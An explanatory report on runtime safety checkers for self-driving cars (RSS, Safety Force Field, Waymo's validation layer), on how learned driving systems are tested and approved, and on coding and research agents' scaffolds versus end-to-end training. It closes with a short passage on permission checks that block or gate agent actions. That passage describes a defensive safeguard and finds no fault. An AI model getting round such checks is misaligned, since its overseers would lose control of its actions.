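| The rear car brakes at 6 instead of 4 | 24 m |
| The rear car is on ice and brakes at 2 | 101 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 instead of 8 | 48 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 68 m |

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the reaction time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm the result for driving in a line. Such checking is worthwhile even for a short derivation, since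 Braun's *Minimum safe distance* (2018) corrected a small error in the original derivation.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. A car that keeps 43 metres behind a car that can brake at 10 m/s² could be 5 metres too close. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends assuming that the front car will brake like a human-driven car rather than a race car, because people assume the same when they follow each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the assumed values, since stricter ones cover more cases but make the car drive more defensively. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) extends the analysis to differences in road conditions and vehicle performance.

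RSS also guarantees only that the car won't cause a crash. A car surrounded by traffic can't escape if another car swerves into it.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) shows how RSS fits into Simplex. The complex driving software stays in control while the distance is safe. When the distance becomes unsafe, a simple controller applies the required braking, then hands control back once the distance is safe with some margin.

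### Safety Force Field and IEEE 2846

NVIDIA's Safety Force Field uses similar physics but handles steering and braking together. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) defines a "claimed set" for each road user. A car's claimed set contains every place it could be at each moment if it braked at any rate from a required minimum to the hardest possible. Before two claimed sets overlap, each road user must brake at the required rate or do something at least as helpful, such as steering away.

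With the braking rates from the RSS example, a following car would need a gap of 20² / 8 − 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The other 18 metres in that example come from the following car's reaction time and its acceleration during that time. Nistér and colleagues leave it to each manufacturer to add a margin for its own car's delay, so the two methods can require about the same distance in practice.

Nistér and colleagues claim an advantage in merging. In slow, dense traffic, a car often has to push diagonally into a lane, so that it is partly in front of another car before it has fully cleared that car. They argue that a rule with separate limits for distance ahead and distance to the side would forbid this if it required at least one of the two distances to be safe. RSS defines separate distances of this kind. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* accuses NVIDIA of imitating RSS.

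Both methods need assumed limits on what other people might do. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the minimum assumptions developers must consider about other road users' motion, such as how fast they might accelerate or brake. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) uses the example of whether a driver should allow for a pedestrian beside the road suddenly jumping sideways into the car's path. Developers must similarly decide how far a cyclist might swing out around a van. They can estimate such limits from recorded traffic, as *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) proposes.

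A company can't use the standard as proof that its car is safe. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that the standard contains no procedure for testing conformity, doesn't prescribe how the car itself should behave, and doesn't guarantee that two conforming cars will be safe together. In the earlier scenario, for example, a car whose designers assumed that others brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared would keep a gap of 35 metres. If the car ahead could brake at 8 metres per second squared, that gap would be 8 metres too short.

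### Waymo's AI checker and NVIDIA's two stacks

Waymo describes its onboard validation layer as a "separate, AI-based safety system". The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. It uses techniques from reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it is more than a list of rules. AI could help with laws that depend on context, such as when a police officer waves a car through a red light. But engineers can't prove a learned checker correct, so Waymo has to show through testing that it is reliable. Waymo's public descriptions don't give the share of dangerous plans that the layer catches or the share of safe plans that it blocks.

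NVIDIA has a more capable fallback. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the new Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end model and a classical driving stack in parallel and picks between them. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* says NVIDIA's full stack consists of the Alpamayo reasoning model, classical driving software, a "policy and safety evaluator" and a safety operating system. Spyrosoft, a software company, says the Safety Force Field comes after both stacks, as a last override before the car acts.

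When the evaluator rejects the model's plan, a classical stack can continue the trip, whereas a simple emergency braking program could only stop the car. But the classical stack is much more complex, and so harder to verify. It may also be least useful in the unusual situations Alpamayo is supposed to help with most. If the evaluator rejects Alpamayo's plan for getting around a fallen tree, the classical stack may have no rule for fallen trees, and the car will probably stop.

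### The cyclist the checker can't see

RSS assumes that perception detects every road user perfectly, as *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) points out. If a cyclist is missing from the object list, a plan to drive straight through the cyclist's position can pass every distance check.

A checker that uses the planner's sensors or forecasts tends to share its mistakes. At Waymo, the part of the model that generates trajectories also produces signals for checking them, so an error there could affect both. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a checker called CLRE that compares each plan with the planner's own forecasts of other road users. They acknowledge that wrong forecasts can invalidate the check, so they added a forward-facing radar that can slow or stop the car independently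 of the planner.

Nistér and colleagues handle small errors by assuming the worst within the measured uncertainty. If a cyclist is measured at 10 metres away, give or take one, the software assumes it is 9 metres away. For missed objects, they propose running the whole calculation on three separate perception systems and allowing only actions that a majority permits. That helps when one system misses the cyclist, but the majority may still be wrong if two systems rely on cameras and the cyclist is wearing dark clothing at night.

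### Strict limits and needless braking

A stricter check rejects more safe plans. CLRE normally checks plans against only the most likely path of each road user, and in 11.2% of the situations that Hu, Wang and colleagues examined, none of its candidate plans passed. When they required the plan to avoid every path that had at least a 10% probability, that share rose to 22.6%. The stricter rule would allow for a cyclist who has a 15% chance of swinging out, but it would leave the car without an acceptable plan about twice as often.

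The fallback can also cause a crash. Suppose the checker reacts to a phantom object while the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, travelling 63 metres before stopping. If the self-driving car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 25 metres and the car behind hits it. If it brakes at 4, the gap never falls below 6 metres. Under RSS the driver behind would be responsible for the crash, but that would not make the passengers' injuries any less severe.

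Even a very accurate checker can cause many false alarms because it runs so often. If it checks a plan ten times a second and wrongly rejects one safe plan in a million, it will intervene needlessly about once every 28 hours. Engineers can require several warnings in a row before the system intervenes, but this delays the response to real dangers. At ten checks a second, waiting for a third warning adds 0.2 seconds, in which a car travelling at 72 km/h covers 4 metres. Uber made the same compromise in Tempe, with a longer delay of one second.

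### Collisions prevented and trips left unfinished

Learned planners make mistakes that a distance rule could catch. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), researchers tested two such planners in 82 simulated cases where the car ahead braked. One planner failed in 57% of the cases and the other in 28%, almost always by hitting the car in front.

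An early self-driving system suggested that a simple check could prevent most such failures. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and added a rule-based fallback, which reduced the planner's collisions by 95%. The combined system drove a real car in downtown San Francisco.

CLRE gave a smaller benefit. On 220 simulated routes, it reduced the end-to-end network VAD's collisions from 117 to 97, and the car completed more of each route. But CLRE also rewrites the planner's trajectories, so this result doesn't isolate the check's effect. On 36 of the routes, the car had 17 collisions without the check and 10 with it, over almost the same distance. With so few collisions, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The software was also too slow to control a real car at the simulator's rate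 of 20 updates a second.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of what a checker costs. Its designers took an end-to-end planner, SparseDriveV2, and added safety features one at a time on simulated routes with unusual hazards:

| Version | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| Rule-based checker added | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| Better perception for the checker added | 0.050 | 74.0% |
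| Recovery manoeuvres added | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| The same, with perfect perception | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The checker prevented almost four-fifths of collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because braking left it stuck. Better perception improved both results by revealing missed road users and removing phantom ones. The experiment had no separate count of needless interventions, but the car with better perception still triggered the fallback 54 times per kilometre, or about once every 18 metres. Recovery manoeuvres such as reversing or steering around an obstacle reduced this to 20 times per kilometre, but led to more collisions than braking alone, because a car that moves past an obstacle can hit something.

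In a separate comparison on 160 routes, adding RSS to the same planner lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%. This is weak evidence against RSS, because the researchers let its braking replace the planner's trajectory only if the braking scored higher on a general measure that included progress. In one scene, RSS's rules required braking as animals crossed the road, but the planner's trajectory scored higher, so the car continued. Another monitor braked only after three consecutive signs that the planner was uncertain. The signs didn't last long enough, and the car hit a pedestrian.

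The most successful version of *AutoAgent0* was also more complex than Simplex. A large vision-language model, Claude Opus 5, chose the recovery manoeuvres, and the rule-based checker tested each one before the car carried it out. The model took seconds to respond, so it could help a car that had already stopped behind an obstacle but would be far too slow to choose an emergency manoeuvre at speed.

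## How can a learned driving system be tested and approved?

The maker of a braking controller can show an approval authority which part of the product meets each requirement. A trained network doesn't divide up this way, so its developers have to support their safety claims mainly with tests. They also retrain the network every few months, and many of the old test results are then from software that no car runs any more.

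### Why ISO 26262 fits a network poorly

ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard for electronics and software, deals with hazards caused by faults. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. The higher the rating, the stricter the work must be. Engineers then break each safety goal down into requirements for the system, its components and individual pieces of code, and test every piece against its requirement.

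To prevent a car from braking hard without a reason, an engineer might require a hand-written controller to ignore any radar reading that lasts less than 0.1 seconds, then point to the ten lines of code that do this and test every path through them. In an end-to-end network, the same behaviour depends on millions of weights that also affect everything else the car does. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run, another of the standard's methods, is also of little use, because almost every image goes through the same multiplications and additions.

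The car can also be dangerous when nothing is broken. It might pass too close to the van because its training data contained few opening doors, even though every chip and line of code is working as intended. Modular pipelines have this problem too. Uber's software in Tempe discarded the pedestrian's tracking history by design, and a learned perception module's errors are as hard to trace as those of any other network. But engineers can write a requirement for a perception module's output, such as detecting 99.99% of cyclists within 50 metres, and measure whether the module meets it.

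### Newer standards and the safety case

Three newer documents cover what ISO 26262 leaves out:

- **ISO 21448** (2022) deals with hazards that arise without a fault, because the system's abilities fall short or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers test the dangerous situations they know about and search for ones they don't.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, including the choice of training data, the evaluation of the trained model and monitoring after release.
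- **UL 4600** (2020) applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no technology, but it lists many hazards that the argument has to address.

A safety case for a driverless taxi might start from the claim that the car is acceptably safe in one city, by day and night, except in snow. Its developers would then divide this into smaller claims:

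| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A broken part won't cause a crash | Engineers disconnect a camera on a test track, and the backup stops the car | A fault that disables the backup too |
| The car drives safely when nothing is broken | Track and simulator tests with cyclists, vans and opening doors | A dangerous situation missing from the tests |
| The training data suit the city | Counts of road users, weather and road types in the recordings | Too few examples of, say, cargo bikes |
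| The remaining risk is low enough | Crash and near-miss rates | An unrealistic simulator, or too few miles |
| The company will notice new problems | Records of how it found and fixed earlier ones | Mistakes that trigger no alarm |

This format suits a network better than line-by-line tracing does, because the evidence can be about the network's behaviour. But it also makes it easier to write a persuasive argument that has a gap, so a good assessor spends most of the time on the last column.

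### How many miles would prove it?

The most direct evidence would be a long record of safe driving. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently, at a rate of r per mile. The probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). A developer whose cars have had none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this probability less than 5%. The highest remaining rate satisfies

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

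In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show that a car does no worse, a developer would therefore need

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a human driver, which is close to the first figure, but they used many versions of its software. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they provide usable evidence much sooner, but a system that causes fewer injuries could still have a rare fault that causes deaths.

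### What retraining does to the evidence

Suppose a company has 1,000 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year, and it releases a new network every two months. Each version drives about 8.3 million miles. Even if no one died in those miles, the company could show only that the version's rate is below 36 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 33 times the human rate.

The earlier miles should still count as some evidence, since a slightly retrained network will probably drive much like its predecessor. But retraining can change any of the network's behaviour, so the company has to show that the important parts have stayed the same or improved.

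A modular pipeline is somewhat easier to retest after a change. If engineers replace only the cyclist detector, their tests of the map-matching software remain valid. The whole car's road record carries over less easily. For example, a planner tuned to a slow detector may brake too early when a faster one reports a cyclist sooner.

Developers can run the old and new networks through the same recorded scenes and look for cases where the new one does worse. They can also estimate risk in simulation:

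crashes per mile = encounters per mile × probability of a crash in each encounter

A simulator can estimate overnight how often a new network would crash in a given situation. If other cars cut in once every 1,000 miles, and the network crashes in 2 of 100,000 simulated cut-ins, the estimate is one such crash every 50 million miles. Its accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are and how accurately real cut-ins were counted, and it leaves out any kind of encounter that nobody thought to simulate.

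A staged release, in which the company first installs the new network in a few cars, protects against a disastrous update much better than against a slightly worse one. Suppose a company averages 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, as Waymo does, and pauses a release if the new version has four or more in its first million miles. A version as safe as the old one would trigger the pause only about 0.5% of the time. A version ten times as dangerous would trigger it about 90% of the time, but one twice as dangerous would do so only about 5% of the time.

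Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes how one company combines such methods. Waymo checks twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The criteria cover whether the system meets its stated requirements, performs well where it will operate, handles known risks and is monitored for new ones. Internal safety bodies judge whether the remaining risk is within targets set beforehand. After release, Waymo compares the cars' record with its predictions.

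Waymo's review process is a sensible answer to the retraining problem, because a new network has to pass the same kind of review as the original. But Waymo sets the targets and decides whether it has met them, and its announcement gives no numerical pass marks. Outsiders can check the crash record only afterwards.

### Approval routes in December 2026

Governments differ in who checks a system, and when:

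| Route | Decision before release | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The maker certifies its own car; some states also license driverless services | Federal vehicle standards, which don't test how well software drives |
| UN Regulation 171, for driver assistance | A national authority approves the system | Limits on manoeuvres, driver monitoring, track and road tests |
| UN rules for automated driving | A national authority approves the system | Safety management, tests and monitoring in service |
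| EU Article 39 exemption | A national authority approves it provisionally, then member states vote | Safety at least equal to that of the rules it doesn't meet |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorises the vehicle | Safe and legal driving with no human watching |
| China | The industry ministry admits each model | Technical tests, and controls on software updates |

The American system relies on checks after release. A company can therefore release a retrained network quickly, but other road users bear some of the risk if the company's tests missed a problem. The safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate a car and order a recall. Two federal investigations into Tesla's FSD are open, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group. One concerns cars that ran red lights.

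Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving cars to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. It also makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services earlier.

China told carmakers in 2025 to report driver-assistance updates to the authorities before sending them to customers, so its rules address retraining more directly than America's. According to Matta's *Tesla FSD*, Tesla still has no firm launch date for its full system in China, although Musk had hoped for approval in early 2026.

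None of these routes requires a modular pipeline or bans an end-to-end network. But Regulation 171 fits a modular system more easily because it sets separate conditions for functions such as changing lanes. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), says some of Tesla's exemptions exist because current law doesn't fully apply to an end-to-end system that works as a single entity.

A limit on cornering or speed applies to what the car does, however the software chose to do it, and a safety envelope can enforce that limit. Tesla therefore overstates its case when it argues that a network trained to imitate good driving is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". A modular system that drove around cities hands-free would need most of the same exemptions as Tesla's. Ford also used Article 39 to get approval for BlueCruise, its hands-free system for motorways.

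### Tesla's application to drive hands-free in Europe

Tesla asked for five exemptions from Regulation 171. Two would let FSD start manoeuvres by itself without requiring the driver's hands on the wheel, one on highways and one on other roads. The other three would let it start a manoeuvre after a warning that the driver is inattentive, corner harder than the rules allow, and exceed the detected speed limit to match other traffic. FSD would remain a Level 2 system.

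The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted Tesla's FSD provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of tests on its track and on public roads. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill, based on emails that Reuters obtained. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla also asked for its safety file to stay sealed.

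Other EU countries may recognise the Dutch approval before the vote. Italy did so provisionally in November (Dobler, 2026, *Italien lässt Teslas Fahrassistenten vorläufig zu*). Loupia (2026), in *L’Italie autorise le FSD de Tesla avant le vote européen*, notes that no other large EU country had done this and that France still refused.

### Eight studies and their limits

The public part of Tesla's case is its evidence dashboard, which contains eight studies. The comparisons below are with people driving Teslas that have automatic emergency braking and similar features:

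| Subject | Tesla's result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.9 billion miles with FSD in ten months of 2025 | North America |
| Warning signs | 73% to 84% fewer automatic emergency stops in North America | No improvement on small local roads in Europe |
| Lane changes | 99% fewer minor collisions on highways, 95% fewer elsewhere | North America |
| Fatigue | A third as many signs of tiredness per mile | North American highways only |
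| Collisions | 40% to 69% fewer with airbags, depending on the road | North America |
| European test driving | No collisions due to FSD in 993,940 miles | Trained drivers supervised |
| Fixed routes | Passed 99% of about 233,000 tests | One route in each of six cities |
| Speeding | No faster than typical nearby traffic in 98% of 680 samples | Leaves out empty roads |

Tesla acknowledges that its fleet studies don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, so drivers' choices about when to use FSD could skew the comparisons. It therefore describes the results as observational associations, not causal estimates. The fixed-route tests partly make up for this because Tesla recorded the weather and time of day.

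The strongest evidence also comes from different software. Tesla's collision data for FSD are all from North America, and RDW says that the American and European versions are not comparable. Even if they were, the comparison with European drivers is less impressive than the headline reductions. These are airbag collisions per million miles:

| Road | FSD, North America | People, North America | People, Europe |
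|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Main road | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Town street | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Small local road | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

On highways and small local roads, FSD in North America did about as well as Tesla owners driving themselves in Europe. If Europe's roads are safer, FSD might crash less there too, so these figures could understate its benefit. Tesla would need European collision data to find out.

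FSD's European test record is too short to show that it crashes less often than human drivers. FSD had no collisions in 993,940 miles, which by the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 per million miles. At the rates Tesla reports for European owners driving themselves, those owners would average about one collision, major or minor, over the same distance and mix of roads, and would have none about a third of the time. Tesla also reports that its trained test drivers had no collisions in nearly 2 million miles of driving by hand, so FSD's clean record could be due as much to the test drivers as to the software.

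The fixed-route tests are more informative because Tesla counted a failure whenever the safety driver had to step in to keep the car safe or legal. Each test was one encounter with a feature such as a crosswalk or traffic light. The car failed 2.5% of the traffic-light tests and 7% of the stop-sign tests. Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical.

With about 380 tests in a single drive, a 99% pass rate still meant nearly four failures per drive. Tesla's figures add up to 2,267 failures in 611 drives, or one every 6 miles or so. One intervention at a junction may have counted as several failures, so drivers may have stepped in less often than that. Even so, the figures are good evidence that the version Tesla tested in 2025 needed an attentive supervisor in European cities.

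The approval therefore depends heavily on whether drivers can supervise the system well. Traficom views the system positively overall and says FSD often makes safer decisions than a person. But it notes that a driver whose hands are off the wheel needs an extra moment to take over, perhaps while the wheel is turning. It has also examined what happens on slippery roads and when the car overtakes near bends and hills, and it warns that a system based on deep learning may perform poorly in situations it wasn't trained for.

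ETSC argues that independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond what the crash-avoidance features already required by EU law provide. Tesla's comparison with cars that have such features partly addresses this objection, but Tesla did the study itself and the drivers chose when to use FSD.

### The vote on 15 December

Drivers could originally set FSD to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, but RDW has approved Tesla's request to cut this to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). According to Matta, the European Commission wrote on 27 November that the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, still needed changes to resolve safety concerns. RDW has recorded no incidents in the Netherlands that required it to intervene (NodoZone, *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos*, 2026).

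A committee of member states is due to consider EU-wide approval of Tesla's system on 15 December. Tesla needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing more than 65% of the EU's population. As of early December, 12 countries allowed the system.

The decision will also affect other carmakers. If the Commission authorises the exemption, it must then begin adapting the ordinary rules, here by proposing amendments to Regulation 171, as ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology.

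Tesla froze the collision data in October 2025 so that it could audit them with RDW, which took several months. Some of the European test data already mixed software versions v13 and v14, and American customers are now receiving v15. If Tesla brings v15 to Europe, regulators will have to decide how much of the existing evidence still applies.

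## Do language-model agents repeat the contest?

Developers of language-model agents face a choice much like the one between a modular pipeline and an end-to-end system. An agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task. The scaffold, or harness, is the hand-written code, prompts and tools around the model. Developers can write a scaffold that fixes the order of the work, or let the model choose its steps and train it by reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Agents have moved towards trained models with light scaffolds in about two years, much faster than cars moved towards end-to-end networks.

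### One software repair, done two ways

Sqlfluff checks database queries for poor style. One of its rules requires COALESCE in place of two similar functions, IFNULL and NVL. Suppose a user wants the rule's warning to name whichever function the query contains.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, built a scaffold that would handle this request in a fixed sequence:

1. **Localisation.** The model reads a list of the project's files and picks the likeliest ones, with help from a search by content. It then narrows three files down to a few functions, and those to the lines that need editing.
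2. **Repair.** The model writes 40 candidate patches.
3. **Validation.** The model writes a test that checks a query containing both functions and expects two different warnings. The scaffold keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests, drops any that fail the new one, and submits the most common patch among the rest.

The model does the work within each stage but never decides what to do next. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the model choose every command. For the same request, the model might write a script that triggers the vague warning, search for the rule's name, edit the file and run the script again. People still designed its tools, including an editor that rejects changes with syntax errors. With these tools, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repair tasks from real Python projects, compared with 11.0% using an ordinary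 command line.

At first, the fixed sequence of steps, used by Agentless, did better. With GPT-4o in both scaffolds, Agentless solved 32.0% of the same benchmark at $0.70 per task, and SWE-agent solved 18.3% at $2.53. But Agentless chose from 40 patches while SWE-agent submitted the result of a single run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed steps.

Neither project trained its model on these repairs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a compromise that kept a version of Agentless's sequence and used reinforcement learning to train the model to write patches. The result resembles a driving pipeline with one learned module. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) found that entries to the benchmark ranged from fixed workflows to agents that chose their own steps.

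### Agents trained on whole tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* presented an agent that searches the web and writes reports. The company trained it by end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. According to OpenAI's system card, *deep research*, another model graded the answers against known solutions or, for open-ended tasks, a list of criteria. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, the team argued that reinforcement learning would probably be critical to building the most powerful agents.

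"End-to-end" has a slightly different meaning here. A web search or a software test isn't differentiable, so errors can't travel back through it as they do through a driving network. Training uses only the result:

change in weights ∝ reward × direction that makes the chosen action more likely

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent trained this way, with a reward that favors short solutions. In a successful attempt with T steps, step i earns r × γ^(T − i), where r is the reward for the correct answer and γ is between 0 and 1. If developers trained a repair agent with r = 1 and γ = 0.95, the first step would earn 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57 in a 12-step repair and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 in a 21-step one.

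Training raised Kimi-Researcher's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, from 8.6% to 26.9%. Moonshot AI argues that hand-written workflows suit only particular models and need frequent manual updates, much as Tesla argues against hand-written driving rules. But the company did not compare its agent with workflows that combine several models, so the result does not establish that the trained agent is better than a good hand-written workflow.

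A scaffold can still improve a trained agent. Kimi-Researcher's scaffold includes software that discards unneeded documents, which lets it continue for more than 50 rounds of work. Without such software, an agent like this can run out of room in its context window within 10 rounds. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* describes another trained agent, whose score on the GAIA benchmark rose from 58.1 to 71.8 when its developers added a summarising tool and combined 16 parallel attempts.

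### The same model in different scaffolds

Several studies held the model fixed and changed the scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used code repairs from public projects. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared AI companies' own scaffolds with a neutral one on private code repairs and recent programming-contest problems. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) used command-line tasks.

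| Study | Design | Difference in success, same model | Difference in cost, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | 7 models, 3 scaffolds, 45 hard repairs; 4 of the models on 445 more | Usually a few points, at most 14 | From under 10% to 4 times |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 models, 3 scaffolds, 642 repairs | 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points | Up to twice the tokens for one model, almost none for another |
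| Arjmandi | 2 models, 2 scaffolds each, 80 tasks | 1.25 points for each model, in opposite directions | Neutral scaffold an estimated 1.2 to 1.6 times dearer |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 scaffolds, 50 tasks | 2 and 8 points | About 40 times the tokens |

Most of the differences in success are small enough to be chance. Liu and Han reran the same model in the same scaffold to measure this. On the hard repairs, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did a change of scaffold, while changing the model changed 26%. Some cost estimates are also uncertain. Arjmandi found that some runs of Claude Opus 4.8 had no usage record, so the neutral scaffold may not have been more expensive for that model.

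Some combinations of model and scaffold work badly. The open-source scaffold OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, possibly because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat one of the other scaffolds by 14 points on the hard repairs. Liu and Han also cite a study in which models fine-tuned in one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when run in another. Wayve faces a similar problem when a carmaker mounts the cameras in a new position.

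To find out which parts of a scaffold help, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built one and switched its parts on and off. These are their results on 500 repairs for the smallest and largest of three related models:

| Scaffold | Nemotron-3 30B | Nemotron-3 550B |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan and purpose-built tools | 25.2%, $0.09 per task | 65.8%, $2.33 per task |
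| No written plan | 13.6%, $0.02 | 67.8%, $3.31 |
| Written plan, command line only | 10.2%, $0.03 | 69.4%, $1.11 |

The small model needed both the plan and the tools. The large one did slightly better without either, although the plan saved money by reducing repeated checks after an edit. Factors other than size also matter, since the score of a 128-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 68.6% to 45.4% when it had only the command line.

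Extra structure can still help strong models with hard problems. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) added a stage that diagnoses a bug by running tests, which raised the success rate by 2.0 to 3.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 8.0 to 8.9 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. On Pro, the system cost $0.64 per repair, compared with $0.40 and $0.52 for two simpler scaffolds.

However, the scaffolds in the first table all let the model choose its next step, so these studies can't show how Agentless's fixed sequence would perform with a current model.

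### Different models in the same scaffold

Changing the model usually makes a larger difference. On SWE-bench Verified, Agentless completed 38.8% of repairs with GPT-4o and 50.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *SWE-Dev* (2025). *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that offers little more than a command line, completed 70.0% with DeepSeek V3.2, 78.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 82.0% with Claude Opus 4.7. In Arjmandi's neutral scaffold, four models scored from 19.7% to 54.4%.

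The model also affects the cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that, in SWE-agent, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 each solved 54% of 50 tasks. Running all the tasks cost $259 with o4-mini at its low setting and about $1,600 to $1,800 with Opus.

The size of this effect depends on which models researchers compare, since including a weak one widens the range. When Dan and colleagues compared three strong models, the choice of model explained only 2.7% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest came from the tasks and from differences between runs.

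These experiments also don't show why the newer models are better. They may have more parameters, better training data or more training in using tools. Tesla similarly changed its training, network and computer between v12 and v14.

### What driving adds to the bitter lesson

Elluswamy cites the bitter lesson in favour of Tesla's design. The lesson is that general methods that use computation ultimately work best. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew it from 70 years of AI research and explained it by the falling cost of computation. Researchers who want quick improvements build in human knowledge of the problem, but far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project.

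Coding agents fit this pattern. In 2024 a fixed sequence of steps beat an agent that chose its own, and by late 2026 the model Kimi K3 could solve 97.5% of Dan and colleagues' repair tasks in mini-SWE-agent. Driving has followed the pattern more slowly. Engineered robots won the DARPA contests long before Tesla and Waymo turned to large learned models.

Driving shows that "ultimately" can mean decades. ALVINN steered a van 35 years before Tesla's customers received v12, and for much of that time engineered software was the better choice. Cheaper computation also helps less inside a car, which has to respond within a fraction of a second using its own chip. It doesn't reduce the hundreds of millions of miles needed to measure a low death rate, either. In some of the driving studies, closed-loop performance stopped improving even as the training data grew.

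Sutton's lesson is about which methods perform best, not whether an outsider can check that they are safe enough. It also doesn't settle the dispute between Tesla and Waymo, because a structured end-to-end system learns from data and computation too.

### Module interfaces, tool calls and written plans

Agentless has the same weakness as a driving pipeline. If localisation picks the wrong three files, the repair stage never receives the right one, just as a planner that receives only boxes gets no information about the van's half-open door. When the model chose files from their names alone, it missed the files it needed in about a fifth of the SWE-bench Lite tasks, so Xia and colleagues added the search by content to find more of them.

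An agent that chooses its own tool calls can go back and open another file. A tool call is still an interface, but the model chooses what to retrieve, and the call can return a whole file instead of an object's position and speed.

Agents can also lose information when a long run produces more text than the model can take in at once, because the scaffold then has to shorten or remove old results. Fan and colleagues gave models a tool to recover removed results, but the models never used it in 36 of 64 experimental settings, and it didn't improve success.

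### Safety envelopes and permission checks

A permission check resembles a safety envelope because it evaluates an action regardless of how the model chose it. Fan and colleagues' scaffold blocks access to files outside the project and refuses to overwrite a file the model hasn't read. It also classifies each action as "allow", "ask" or "deny".

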